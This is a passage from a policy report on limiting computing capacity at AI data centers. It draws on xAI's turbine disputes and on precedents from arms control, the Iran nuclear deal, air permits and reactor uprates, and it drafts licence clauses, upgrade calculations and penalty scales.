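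xAI said in June 2025 that the temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", as Fortune (2025) reported. Officials cited an exemption that let them run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the opponents replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. The county health department, according to the Memphis Flyer, considered the temporary turbines irrelevant to the application for the 15 permanent ones. This meant that the permit review covered fewer than half of the machines on the site. The department approved the 15 in July 2025, after xAI had removed the others. In December the county's air board dismissed appeals as moot, which left the legality of the earlier operation undecided.

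xAI then used the same approach on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued. As The Vanguard USA summarises the complaint, the company installed turbines between August and December 2025 without air permits and had at least 27 by April. The state regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, had written in July 2025 that it understood the machines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. In March 2026 it approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

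The number of temporary turbines kept rising and reached 69 by July 2026. That month xAI and the regulator agreed on a timetable for removing all of them, while the 41 permanent turbines would stay. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reports that the removal will take until July 2027 and that a permitted 1.2 GW plant will replace the temporary turbines.

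The computing plans grew at the same time. SpaceX told investors that the next phase of Colossus 2 would add at least 220,000 GB300 processors and more than 400 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents at the Aiken ratio of about 2.5 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the plan for four Colossus buildings at about 860,000 GB300s. It also quotes Musk as expecting around 1.2 million Nvidia Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. An air permit can slow such a phase by limiting the available power, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the added compute.

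So far the courts have ruled against xAI without deciding whether it broke the law. On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, which the department had presented as a matter of national security (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*). On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss it and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

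The October ruling makes it much harder to describe the turbines as lawful growth under a weak rule. But xAI can point out that the regulator had accepted its reading of the exemption before the turbines arrived, and the regulator still says the ruling does not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The regulator has been stricter about the construction work. In August it sent xAI two notices of violation for starting to build on about 30 acres without the water permits that state law requires, with a penalty of up to $25,000 a day. xAI says it is cooperating and wants to settle both matters in a single agreed order.

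## Choosing a rule for upgrades: examples from missiles, centrifuges and power plants

Earlier limits on missiles, uranium enrichment, air pollution and reactor power each needed a rule on which upgrades to allow, because owners wanted to improve equipment that the limit already covered. An authority that caps an AI site has the same problem.

### Missile silos: limiting the container

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in May 1972. For five years, neither could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). But Article IV let both countries modernise and replace the missiles and launchers they had, as long as they did not convert a launcher for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile or "significantly" increase the dimensions of a silo (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *SALT I*). On the day of signing, the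 two delegations agreed to limit any increase to 10–15 percent of the existing dimensions.

The Aerospace Corporation (2021) commentary explains that the conversion ban was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, its largest. The agreement did not provide for inspections, so each country had to monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensors. The size of a silo is easier to judge from a distance than the capabilities of the missile inside. The Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of "heavy", and the United States announced its own on the last day: any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service.

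The Soviet Union then put a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos built for the light SS-11. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) concluded that this got around the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained. But the State Department's compliance report of July 1979, part of a U.S. Senate hearing record, states that the SS-19's size did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. At the hearing, Ambassador Buchheim, who dealt with compliance questions in the two countries' joint commission, told senators that such one-sided statements don't bind the other party.

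*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructs the Soviet force from archival documents. In 1972 it had 1,293 modern ICBMs with one warhead each. By 1978 the number of missiles had grown by 10 percent, to 1,416, but almost 500 of them carried several warheads that could hit separate targets, more than 3,000 in all. The 170 SS-19s deployed by then carried six warheads each, or 1,020 in total, while the same number of the original SS-11s would have carried 170. The silo rule was only partly responsible, because SALT I didn't limit warheads. The United States also took advantage of this and had about 2,200 ICBM warheads by the mid-1970s.

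The agreed percentage was also ambiguous. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so

volume = π × (diameter ÷ 2)<sup>2</sup> × depth

Widening a missile silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent, and deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the increase to 52 percent. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, capped the increase at 32 percent of the silo's original internal volume, however the owner divided it between diameter and depth (The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). A second refit therefore could not use the enlarged silo as its starting point. SALT II also defined heavy missiles by their weight at launch and the weight they could deliver. But the SS-19 was already deployed by then, and a senator at the hearing described it as the new limit for light missiles.

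A percentage limit also needs an accurate baseline. SALT II let a new missile's volume exceed the old one's by 5 percent, but American estimates of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, as *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* pointed out. An authority that relied only on satellite images could hardly enforce a 5 percent growth limit at an AI site like Wuhu, where one revision cut the estimate of computing capacity by 45 percent.

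An authority that limits only halls or megawatts would repeat the main mistake of SALT I, since an owner can fit far more computing into the same hall. The Soviet case also shows why the authority should ask early about planned equipment. According to Podvig, work on the SS-19 began in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the upgrade was already under development when the United States accepted the silo rule. For an AI site, the list of chips on order would show what equipment is planned.

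### Centrifuges: replacing like with like

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited the centrifuges themselves, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The limit in the main text, in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal*, is on "total installed uranium enrichment capacity". According to the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, Iran could keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its basic model, the IR-1, at its main enrichment plant at Natanz for ten years. They had to stay in their existing configuration, in at most 30 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges.

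Because the limit covered the model of centrifuge as well as the number, Iran could not raise capacity by installing faster machines. Surplus centrifuges, including the newer IR-2m, went into a hall at Natanz that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored continuously. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 with another from storage, but only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could make more IR-1s only once the stock of spares fell to 500, and then only about as fast as machines broke.

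Iran also had to remove pipework and electrical equipment that served the surplus machines, so it could not simply put the centrifuges back and switch them on. The IAEA would monitor rotor tubes and bellows, two key parts of a centrifuge, along with the equipment that makes them. This monitoring was to last 20 years, twice as long as the cap on centrifuge numbers, and made a hidden plant harder to supply.

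By January 2016 Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. About 2,000 of them came from Fordow, its underground site (Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*). The rule had only a short trial, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Storage also had a weakness, because it left most of the surplus machines usable. For one cascade at a pilot plant, the annex went further and required Iran to remove the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

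At the example site, the same rule would let the owner replace broken H100s only with other H100s, after an inspector had confirmed each failure. Iran's stock of 500 spares was about 10 percent of the machines in use at Natanz. The same share at the example site would be 7,100 H100s, so seals and cameras would matter as much in the storeroom as in the halls. The authority should also consider requiring the owner to destroy replaced chips or sell them to another declared site.

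Like-for-like replacement is easy to check, but it would become a burden within a few years. Iran could manufacture IR-1s itself, whereas the owner of an AI site depends on a chipmaker that stops producing old models. Suppose 1,000 H100s fail and only a chip with 2.5 times the TPP is still on sale. Installing 400 of those would keep the site's TPP the same, but a same-model rule would forbid it. The authority would eventually have to allow such exchanges, and would then need agreed figures for each model. The Iran annex similarly called for a standard description of each centrifuge type and a procedure for measuring the performance of three of the types.

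### Air pollution: judging a project or the whole plant

The Clean Air Act, the law at issue in the dispute over xAI's turbines, requires the owner of a large polluting plant to get a permit before making a "major modification". *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, a regulation in the eCFR, defines this as a physical or operational change that causes both a significant increase in emissions of a pollutant from the project itself and a significant *net* increase from the plant as a whole.

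The owner does this calculation before construction. For existing equipment, the owner compares expected emissions with actual past emissions. New equipment counts at its full potential to emit, however little the owner plans to use it. To get the net figure, the owner then adds other creditable increases at the plant and subtracts creditable decreases, going back to five years before construction starts. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement don't count as modifications. Longer operating hours generally don't either, unless a permit condition forbids them.

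The five-year total applies only if the project is significant by itself, so an owner can avoid it with a series of small projects. Suppose the authority for the example site copied this test and treated 12 million TPP as significant. A project that added 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, would need no permit. Fifty such projects would add 35,000 H100s, half the site's original capacity, without a review.

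Regulators therefore have to decide whether changes that an owner presents separately are parts of one project, a step they call aggregation. In EPA (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to revise the definition of a project. The agency also wanted better records of minor modifications and proposed that any emissions decrease an owner used to offset an increase must be enforceable. A site authority would need a similar condition if owners could offset new chips by retiring old ones, because otherwise an owner could count old chips as retired but keep running them.

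Owners can avoid arguments about individual projects by applying for a plantwide applicability limit. EPA set out the rules for these limits in December 2002, in the Federal Register. Each one caps a plant's total annual emissions of a pollutant for ten years, and the owner may change equipment freely as long as the total stays below the cap. The regulation sets the level as follows:

plantwide limit = actual emissions in the baseline period + one significant amount

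The baseline period is 24 consecutive months, and the owner must subtract the emissions of any unit it has permanently shut down since then. With a margin of 12 million TPP, the same formula would set the example site's cap at about 1.13 billion TPP. The owner could add 700 H100s once, but adding another 700 would exceed the cap.

The margin applies only once. To raise the limit, the owner must show that the plant would exceed it even if its larger existing units had controls as good as the best available. The owner must also get a permit for every unit that contributes to the increase, however small the increase is. The public has at least 30 days to comment. For AI sites, the equivalent of better controls could be better scheduling and software, and the owner would have to show that these could not meet its needs.

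Plantwide limits can also fall. If a plant's emissions at renewal are at least 80 percent of its limit, the regulator may renew the limit at the same level. If they are lower, the regulator may choose a lower limit that is closer to what the plant emits. The example site would reach the 80 percent mark at about 56,800 H100s. This rule would prevent a large unused allowance from lasting forever, though an owner might keep old chips plugged in to protect it.

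Under the scheme, the owner must calculate for each month the total emissions of all units over the previous 12 months, and the limit becomes invalid if the monitoring system doesn't meet the requirements. An AI site's cap would need an equally strict rule for keeping the chip list up to date.

### Reactors: approving every increase

A US nuclear reactor's licence states the maximum thermal power at which the reactor may run. The operator can raise that limit only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves an application for a "power uprate". Every increase needs a licence amendment, even one of less than 2 percent, according to NRC guidance on the smallest uprates.

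The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* sorts applications into classes by size and the work involved, and Power Magazine describes what the larger ones require. The number approved in each class comes from the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*.

| Class | Typical increase | What changes at the plant | Approved, 1977–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2 percent | More accurate measurement of reactor power | 73 |
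| Stretch | Up to 7 percent | Instrument settings, within the plant's design capacity | 65 |
| Extended | Up to 20 percent | Major equipment | 34 |

The 34 extended uprates account for about half of the 24,089 MW of thermal power that the NRC has approved in uprates, so it makes sense to give them the fullest review. The percentage increase alone doesn't determine an uprate's class. Monticello's 6.3 percent uprate in 1998 was classed as extended, while Millstone 3's 7 percent uprate in 2008 was classed as a stretch.

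Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant in Nebraska, shows why even the smallest increases deserve review. In January 2004 the NRC approved an uprate from 1,500 to 1,524 MW, which relied on more accurate flow meters. The supplier then told the operator that possible inaccuracies in the meters ruled out the increase. Before using the extra power, the operator asked to go back to 1,500 MW, and the NRC agreed within a week. Likewise, if the owner of an AI site asks for more chips because a new test rates its existing ones as slower, the authority should examine the test as carefully as the chips.

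A reactor's increases can still add up. The NRC approved four for Peach Bottom 2 between 1994 and 2017:

1.05 × 1.0162 × 1.124 × 1.0166 ≈ 1.22

Together they raised the reactor's power by about 22 percent, more than any single uprate in the NRC's table. This shows that requiring permission for each increase doesn't limit the total, even when the operator evades nothing, since the NRC reviewed every step. The table includes only approvals, so it doesn't show how often the agency refused an increase or persuaded an operator to ask for less.

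Reviewing an uprate also takes months. Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*, written when the NRC had approved 105 uprates, lists review times of six to eight months for the smallest class and 12 to 16 months for the others. The NRC wanted about five years' notice of possible applications for larger uprates so that it could plan its budget.

### Comparing the rules

The Clean Air Act appears twice in the table because its project test and its plantwide limit treat small changes so differently.

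| Rule | What it counts | Who must act first | Can small changes accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I silo rule | Launchers and silo dimensions | The other country, which has to notice a change and object | Not in silo size, but freely inside the silo |
| Iran agreement | Number, model and location of centrifuges | Iran, which needs the IAEA to confirm a failure | No |
| Clean Air Act project test | Emissions increase from a project | The owner, which calculates whether it needs a permit | Yes, if each project stays below the threshold |
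| Clean Air Act plantwide limit | Total emissions of the plant | The owner, which must apply to exceed the limit | Only up to the limit |
| NRC power uprates | Licensed thermal power | The owner, which must apply for every increase | Yes, with approval each time |

For an AI site, the plantwide limit is the best model. It caps the total against a fixed baseline and lets the owner choose equipment. If the total is measured in TPP and memory bandwidth, the owner can replace old chips with fewer, faster ones without a dispute over whether the change was routine. The authority could borrow the NRC's size classes to decide how much work an application needs, and the Iran agreement's monitored storage for chips that leave the halls.

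The drawback is that inspectors must identify every chip model and keep its figures up to date. With a same-model rule, they would only have to recognise and count one kind of chip. That simpler rule may suit a small site, or a short freeze during which the owner doesn't expect to replace many chips.

Who must act first also matters a lot. The United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviet Union in early 1975, when deployment had already begun, and it took over two years to determine the missile's characteristics with confidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II as far as it could. An owner that can't use new equipment until the authority approves it has a reason to supply clear information.

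### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips improve much faster than reactors. Peach Bottom 2 took 23 years to gain 22 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40 percent a year, and at that rate it gains 22 percent in about seven months. It would improve by 57 percent during a 16-month review, so the chips in an application could be out of date before the authority decided. The authority could approve a quantity of TPP and memory bandwidth instead of a particular chip, and let the owner choose the model later.

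Chips are also easier to move than the equipment in these examples. About 90 servers of the type at the example site would hold roughly 710 H100s, close to the US licence trigger, and would fit in a few trucks. A limit on one site is meaningful for a silo or a reactor because it stays in place. SALT I left mobile missiles for later talks because the two countries could not agree on them. The Iran agreement came closest to controlling movable equipment, but it needed named locations, monitored storage and checks on the manufacture of parts. A site-based cap on chips would need similar measures beyond the site.

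Software changes are even harder to fit into the older rules. A developer can move a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic without touching the hardware, and a chipmaker could ship a chip with part of its speed disabled and unlock it later with an update. Rules based on silo dimensions and centrifuge counts don't address such changes, but the Clean Air Act has a useful concept, "potential to emit", which means the most a plant could emit under its physical design, unless an enforceable restriction sets a lower limit. By the same reasoning, an authority should count a chip at the highest speed its hardware could reach, and accept a lower figure only if the owner can't remove the restriction.

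## Writing the conditions into each approval

The cap on the example site is enforceable only if the approval for each stage states what the owner may install and switch on, and what it must report. The clauses below are proposals, though several have precedents in US export rules.

### Clauses that define the limit

The approval should begin by limiting all installed chips to a combined 1.12 billion TPP and 238,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. If the halls open one at a time, the approval for the first hall should allow only half of each figure. Otherwise the owner could use the whole allowance before the second review. The bandwidth limit covers upgrades that leave TPP unchanged, such as a switch to H200s. Having two limits gives less flexibility to the owner, who will usually reach one before the other. An annex can list the TPP and bandwidth of each permitted chip model, and the owner could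 not install a new model until a data sheet or a laboratory had supplied its figures. This would answer any objection from owners that nobody can apply today's units to chips that don't exist yet.

A workable definition of an upgrade is any change to hardware, networks or software that raises a chip's rated speed or memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, or the number of chips that can work together. The definition has to cover more than deliveries, because otherwise an owner could buy chips with part of their speed disabled and unlock it after the inspection. US law already regulates some changes that involve no delivery. National Law Review explains that, under the November 2026 rule, an exporter that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that a later switch to serving restricted customers will need authorisation.

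The definition covers only rated figures and links. It leaves out better algorithms and lower-precision arithmetic that the chip already supports. Operators could fairly object to a definition that included every speed-up, because they update software every day and would have to ask permission each time. They still have to keep a log of firmware and network changes.

A third clause should measure every change from the original baseline, so that a series of small upgrades can't avoid review:

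current total = baseline + everything added since − everything certified as removed

The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders did this only in part. According to Mondaq, it allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, however many shipments that took. Splitting an order didn't raise the limit, but the count restarted every January, so a recipient could have added about 1,700 H100s a year, or 17,000 in a decade. A permanent count requires the owner to keep records for the life of the site and hand them to any buyer. Owners will object that a 2026 baseline will look absurd in 2036. The authority can respond by setting a new ceiling after a full review, while still tracking how far the site has grown since the first ceiling was set.

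The approval also has to say which other sites count towards the limit. It could reuse the November rule's test for linked sites. Holland & Knight explain that the rule requires suppliers to ask who controls a customer as well as who owns it. A site licence needs both tests, because an owner could otherwise put each hall in a separate company and link the halls by fibre.

This clause is the hardest to draft fairly. Most cloud companies connect their data centers and copy data between them for backup, so a loose test would treat a company's whole fleet as one site. Common ownership should therefore create only a presumption that two sites are linked, which the owner can rebut by limiting the connection between them. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry a lot of backup traffic, but it would take 160 seconds to complete one full exchange of updates for a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each,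 which is far too long to repeat after every training step. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make this limit less effective, so the authority should be able to revise the permitted speed. The owner could not pool its sites without a new decision.

### Clauses that govern each change

The owner should notify the authority before installing anything that counts as an upgrade, preferably when it places the order. In Memphis and Southaven, regulators were still reviewing permits for xAI's permanent turbines while temporary ones were already running. Notice at the time of the order gives the authority months to decide before a shipment arrives.

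Delays are expensive, so the authority should have a deadline too. A stage like the one that opened at Stargate Abilene in November 2026 costs about $7.8 billion. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, leaving that equipment idle for 30 days costs the owner about $64 million, not counting any loss in the chips' value. American companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) previously needed licences that could take months and were often late, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Under the US rule that replaced those licences, described below, officials have 30 days to decide whether to approve a further company and five more to tell it. If the authority misses its deadline, the owner could go ahead with a replacement that stays within the ceiling, but a missed deadline should never permit an increase above it.

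Old chips must leave service when new ones arrive. If the owner only has to promise to retire them, it could keep both sets running. The clause should require the owner to disconnect the old chips and put them in sealed storage before it powers up their replacements, then destroy them or send them to another declared site within 60 days. Operators usually want to run old and new systems side by side while they move customers across. A small temporary allowance would cover that, for example 2 percent of the ceiling (about 22 million TPP) for 14 days.

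A removal clause helps enforce the ceiling at one site, but the objection that it only moves computing capacity elsewhere is partly right. The clause can limit the national total only if the receiving site also has a ceiling. Recording the destination at least lets the authority keep track of the chips.

### Clauses that open the next stage

Before switching on the second hall, the owner should have to prove what is in the first. The evidence would be an up-to-date chip list, a passed random inspection, meter readings from the first hall, and a signed statement of links to other sites. The January 2026 rule on chips for China is a precedent for requiring evidence first. The exporter must have the chip tested and certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026).

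The inspection is a modest burden, since opening 299 servers for the random check would interrupt about 3 percent of those at the example site when both halls are full. Operators worry more that an unfriendly authority could keep asking for more evidence and never approve the expansion. The first approval should therefore list all the evidence required for later stages, and the authority should be able to add to that list only by amending the licence.

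Permission for the next stage should expire if the evidence doesn't arrive. Without such a clause, an owner that ignores a request for evidence keeps its permission until somebody revokes it. The November rule reverses that incentive for suppliers by presuming that they know of a prohibited use if a data center won't give them enough information about its customers.

The US rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42 access to advanced chips without a licence, but their approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also extend the approval by issuing a notice, so the date holds only if the agency chooses not to move it. The expiry ends new licence-free deliveries but does not require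 the companies to give up chips they already have.

Lenders will dislike any clause that can stop a project worth billions over missing paperwork. To make the clause more reasonable, the approval should pause the deadline while the owner waits for an inspector, and expiry should affect only the unopened stage, so that a late report doesn't shut down a working hall.

### Which authority can impose the clauses

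If the example site were in the United States, no existing authority could clearly impose all of these clauses on it. BIS comes closest in expertise, since it already uses TPP as a measure, traces corporate ownership and counts linked sites together. But its power comes from control over exports, so it can attach conditions to a foreign data center's licence but not to chips that an American company uses in the United States.

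Utilities and grid operators, by contrast, can decide how many megawatts a site receives and when, which suits approval in stages. Prisco (2026), in *Data center site selection strategy update*, describes a planned registration class for computing sites with at least 20 MW of connected capacity and 1 MW of IT load. She expects enforceable duties on monitoring, testing and operation to begin in 2027, with the aim of keeping the grid stable. Grid operators care how much power a chip draws and how suddenly that changes, so they would have little legal basis for refusing a faster chip that behaved the same way electrically.

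A legislature can change that. A Florida law that took effect in July 2026 prohibits utilities from serving large customers under foreign control, a condition unrelated to electricity supply. A state could similarly forbid a utility to connect a new hall until a separate compute authority had approved it. The utility would only have to check for the approval, so it would not need to understand TPP.

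Local governments control land use and can issue conditional use permits, which allow a project on a particular site if the owner meets stated conditions. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), written for groups that want to stop or slow data center construction, lists these permits among local tools, along with zoning, noise limits, water protection and limits on energy use. A county could probably use a permit to require notice of new construction or higher power use. A condition on chip models would be harder to defend as a land use rule, and the county's authority would end at its border.

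Governments can also attach terms to money and land. Prisco reports that Virginia's House of Delegates wanted to make a $1.6 billion data center tax exemption depend on environmental compliance, and that the question was unresolved in May 2026. A state could offer such an exemption only to owners that accept a compute ceiling. This would be weaker than a licence because owners could decline the exemption, but it would avoid the question of whether the state may regulate chips directly. A federal executive order in December 2025 also threatened states that restrict AI growth.

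A cap that applied to every large American site would therefore need a new federal law. Until then, existing bodies could at most divide the work, with a state law to connect the utility's control over electricity to another body's judgement about computing capacity.

### Staged approvals in practice

Approvals for the Gulf have moved away from quantity limits. In May 2025 the United States made deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to allow large exports of advanced chips, with strict security and reporting requirements for selected users, according to Mondaq (2026). The largest planned site is a 5 GW campus in the UAE, which would include the 1 GW Stargate UAE project. If all of that gigawatt went to IT equipment, and the hardware provided as much computing per watt as Lake Mariner's, Stargate UAE would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

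Since 10 July 2026, the UAE's government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have been able to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. The rule sets no ceiling on the number of chips. It approves companies instead of sites or stages, so BIS doesn't review the fifth gigawatt separately from the first. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* notes that every end user must be an approved entity. BIS will judge further applicants partly on their compliance record. The November rule kept these exemptions. But approval does not override end-use controls, such as the November limit on renting to restricted customers, so G42 could still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

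The Straits Times noted in *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* that Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status. Humain, the AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, won US approval in late 2025 to buy 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It expected to need 400,000 over the following four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. The approval covered less than a tenth of that total, giving Washington several later opportunities to review the project.

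The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain announced a further 84 MW in October 2026, to be added in stages. About 14 MW would run 6,000 Blackwell-generation B300s, and 70 MW would run 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips. Together the 27,000 chips would supply roughly 169,000 H100-equivalents, using the Aiken ratio for the B300s and the projected Abilene density for the Vera Rubin chips. At the Aiken ratio, 35,000 B300s would supply about 88,000. Under a licence that counted chips without naming a model, the October plan would count as the smaller of the two.

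American states mostly regulate other effects of data centers. Texas's Senate Bill 6 sets disconnection protocols for loads of 75 MW or more, and in August 2026 the state moved to slow construction and require more disclosure. Pennsylvania is in Prisco's highest-risk group, which covers states with moratoria or bans, or bills proposing them. A moratorium restricts construction but not what an owner may install in a finished hall.

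| Measure | Condition | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved recipients, no quantity limit | Who gets compute |
| Humain approval | 35,000 Blackwell chips | Compute, by chip count |
| November 2026 rule | Licence above 12 million TPP for restricted customers | Compute, by speed |
| Texas SB 6 | Disconnection protocols from 75 MW | Power |
| Pennsylvania | Risk of a moratorium or ban | Construction |
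| Virginia HB 1393 | Loads from 25 MW pay for new generation | Cost |
| Virginia HB 153 | Permit from 100 MW, with a noise study | Siting and noise |
| Florida SB 484 | Water permit from 50 MW, full cost of service | Water, cost and foreign control |

The example site meets every megawatt threshold in the table, but none of the state laws would prevent a refit that tripled its computing capacity on the same power. These laws can still stop a project completely. Prisco describes a development at Fort Meade, Florida, that had local approval but halted because of limits on water.

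A federal survey may at least give officials better information, though it would set no limit on computing capacity. The US Energy Information Administration has piloted a questionnaire that asks data centers about their IT specifications, electricity, cooling and floor area. In April 2026 its administrator confirmed that a mandatory national version would follow.

### A request to replace a third of the chips

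Suppose the owner of the example site wants to replace 23,700 of its 71,000 H100s with B300s. The chips being replaced use about 33 MW. At 2.3 kW per B300, the ratio in Humain's plan, that much power would run 14,200 B300s, and the owner asks to install that many.

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the B300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, and gives it 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its TPP is therefore 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. The new totals would be:

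TPP = 47,300 × 15,800 + 14,200 × 60,000 ≈ 1.60 billion

memory bandwidth = 47,300 × 3.35 + 14,200 × 8 ≈ 272,000 TB/s

The authority can't grant the request as it stands, because the site would exceed its TPP ceiling by 43 percent and its bandwidth ceiling by 14 percent, although it would hold fewer chips than before and use no more power. Counted at 8 bits, the total would still be 17 percent too high, at about 1.32 billion TPP, so it wouldn't help the owner to argue that it trains its models at 8 bits and will never use the 4-bit speed.

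| Decision | H100s | B300s | TPP | Memory bandwidth | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as submitted | 47,300 | 14,200 | 1.60 billion | 272,000 TB/s | 99 MW |
| Refusal | 71,000 | 0 | 1.12 billion | 238,000 TB/s | 99 MW |
| Partial approval | 47,300 | 6,200 | 1.12 billion | 208,000 TB/s | 81 MW |
| Approval with removals | 17,000 | 14,200 | 1.12 billion | 171,000 TB/s | 57 MW |

A complete refusal is hard to justify if the owner has supplied its evidence, because the ceiling leaves room for some B300s once the old chips are gone. Partial approval allows 6,200 of them but leaves idle about 18 MW that the old chips used. Approval with removals allows all 14,200 if the owner removes 54,000 H100s instead of 23,700. The site would then supply the same TPP on little more than half the power.

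The two approvals suit different owners. Memory bandwidth falls by 13 percent with partial approval and by 28 percent with the larger exchange, which could be a real loss to a company that mainly serves users. The larger exchange also releases more old hardware. Its 54,000 removed H100s would have a combined TPP of about 850 million, or 71 times the US licence trigger. An authority that can't track these chips to their next site should prefer partial approval.

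If the authority can follow them, it doesn't need to choose a particular mix. It can approve any number of H100s (h) and B300s (b) that satisfies both limits:

15,800h + 60,000b ≤ 1.12 billion

3.35h + 8b ≤ 238,000

An eight-chip B300 server has a TPP of 480,000, slightly less than that of four H100 servers, so when the site is at its ceiling, the owner should disconnect four old servers before switching on each new one. If the owner still wants the full 1.60 billion TPP, it should apply openly to raise the ceiling by 43 percent. Unlike a routine replacement, that would need a full review of what the extra capacity is for.

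### When a site exceeds its ceiling

An approval needs penalties that the authority would use. If the authority can respond to an excess only by closing the site, it will probably overlook most excesses. The table gives one possible scale of penalties, with illustrative dates and amounts. 6 million TPP, or about 380 H100s, is half the US licence trigger.

| Response | When it applies | What the owner must do |
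|---|---|---|
| Correction | The records are wrong but the site is within its ceiling | Correct the list within 14 days and accept a larger sample |
| Period to cure | The owner reports a real excess of up to 6 million TPP | Return below the ceiling within 30 days |
| Power-off under seal | The excess is larger, or the cure period has run out | Disconnect the surplus within 48 hours |
| Suspension of the next stage | Inspectors find an excess the owner didn't report, or evidence is missing | Pass a new inspection before opening more capacity |
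| Loss of the licence | The owner hides chips, breaks a seal or refuses inspection | Wind down AI operations on a fixed timetable |

The authority should treat an honest mistake differently from concealment, even when the numbers are the same. Similarly, most violations of US export law don't require proof of intent, but agencies treat intent as a reason for a heavier penalty (Mondaq, 2026).

Leaving surplus chips on during a cure period can defeat the purpose of the cap. If the example site were 10 percent over, 7,100 extra H100s running at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days would perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold for presumed systemic risk. The 380 H100s in the table could perform about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 30 days. The November rule's 90-day transition is reasonable for operators whose existing business became subject to a new licence, but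 too long for an owner that has exceeded a known ceiling. A cure clause also has to specify exactly who may use it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that important questions remain about which existing arrangements qualify for the November rule's transition.

In the power-off step, inspectors would put numbered seals on the power connections of the surplus servers. Turning off 7,100 H100s that had been running at full load should also lower the reading on the hall's meter by about 10 MW, which the inspectors could check. The owner would lose the income from those chips but keep the hardware while it appealed or applied for a higher ceiling.

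While the second hall is still empty, the authority can best enforce the conditions by threatening to suspend the next stage, because the owner and its lenders have money tied up in that hall. This threat ends once the last hall opens, so the authority could also hold a deposit from the start and return it in parts after successful inspections. Prisco expects grid operators to ask for milestone deposits and other financial assurance before they connect large loads, so developers may already be used to the idea.

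Fines should increase with the size of the excess. Civil penalties under US export law can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the fixed amount would pay for only about 12 chips. Twice the value of 7,100 H100s would be roughly $440 million, a significant sum even for a large developer.

Taking away the licence is difficult in practice because the chips remain in the building. BIS can deny a company further exports, but the company can still run the chips it already has. A utility can disconnect the whole site, including servers that handle a hospital's records. The licence should therefore name an independent operator that can take over essential services while inspectors seal the AI halls. Chips that stop working without a valid licence might eventually make this step easier, but the clause should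 work without them.

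## Checking how much hardware exists, at the site and elsewhere

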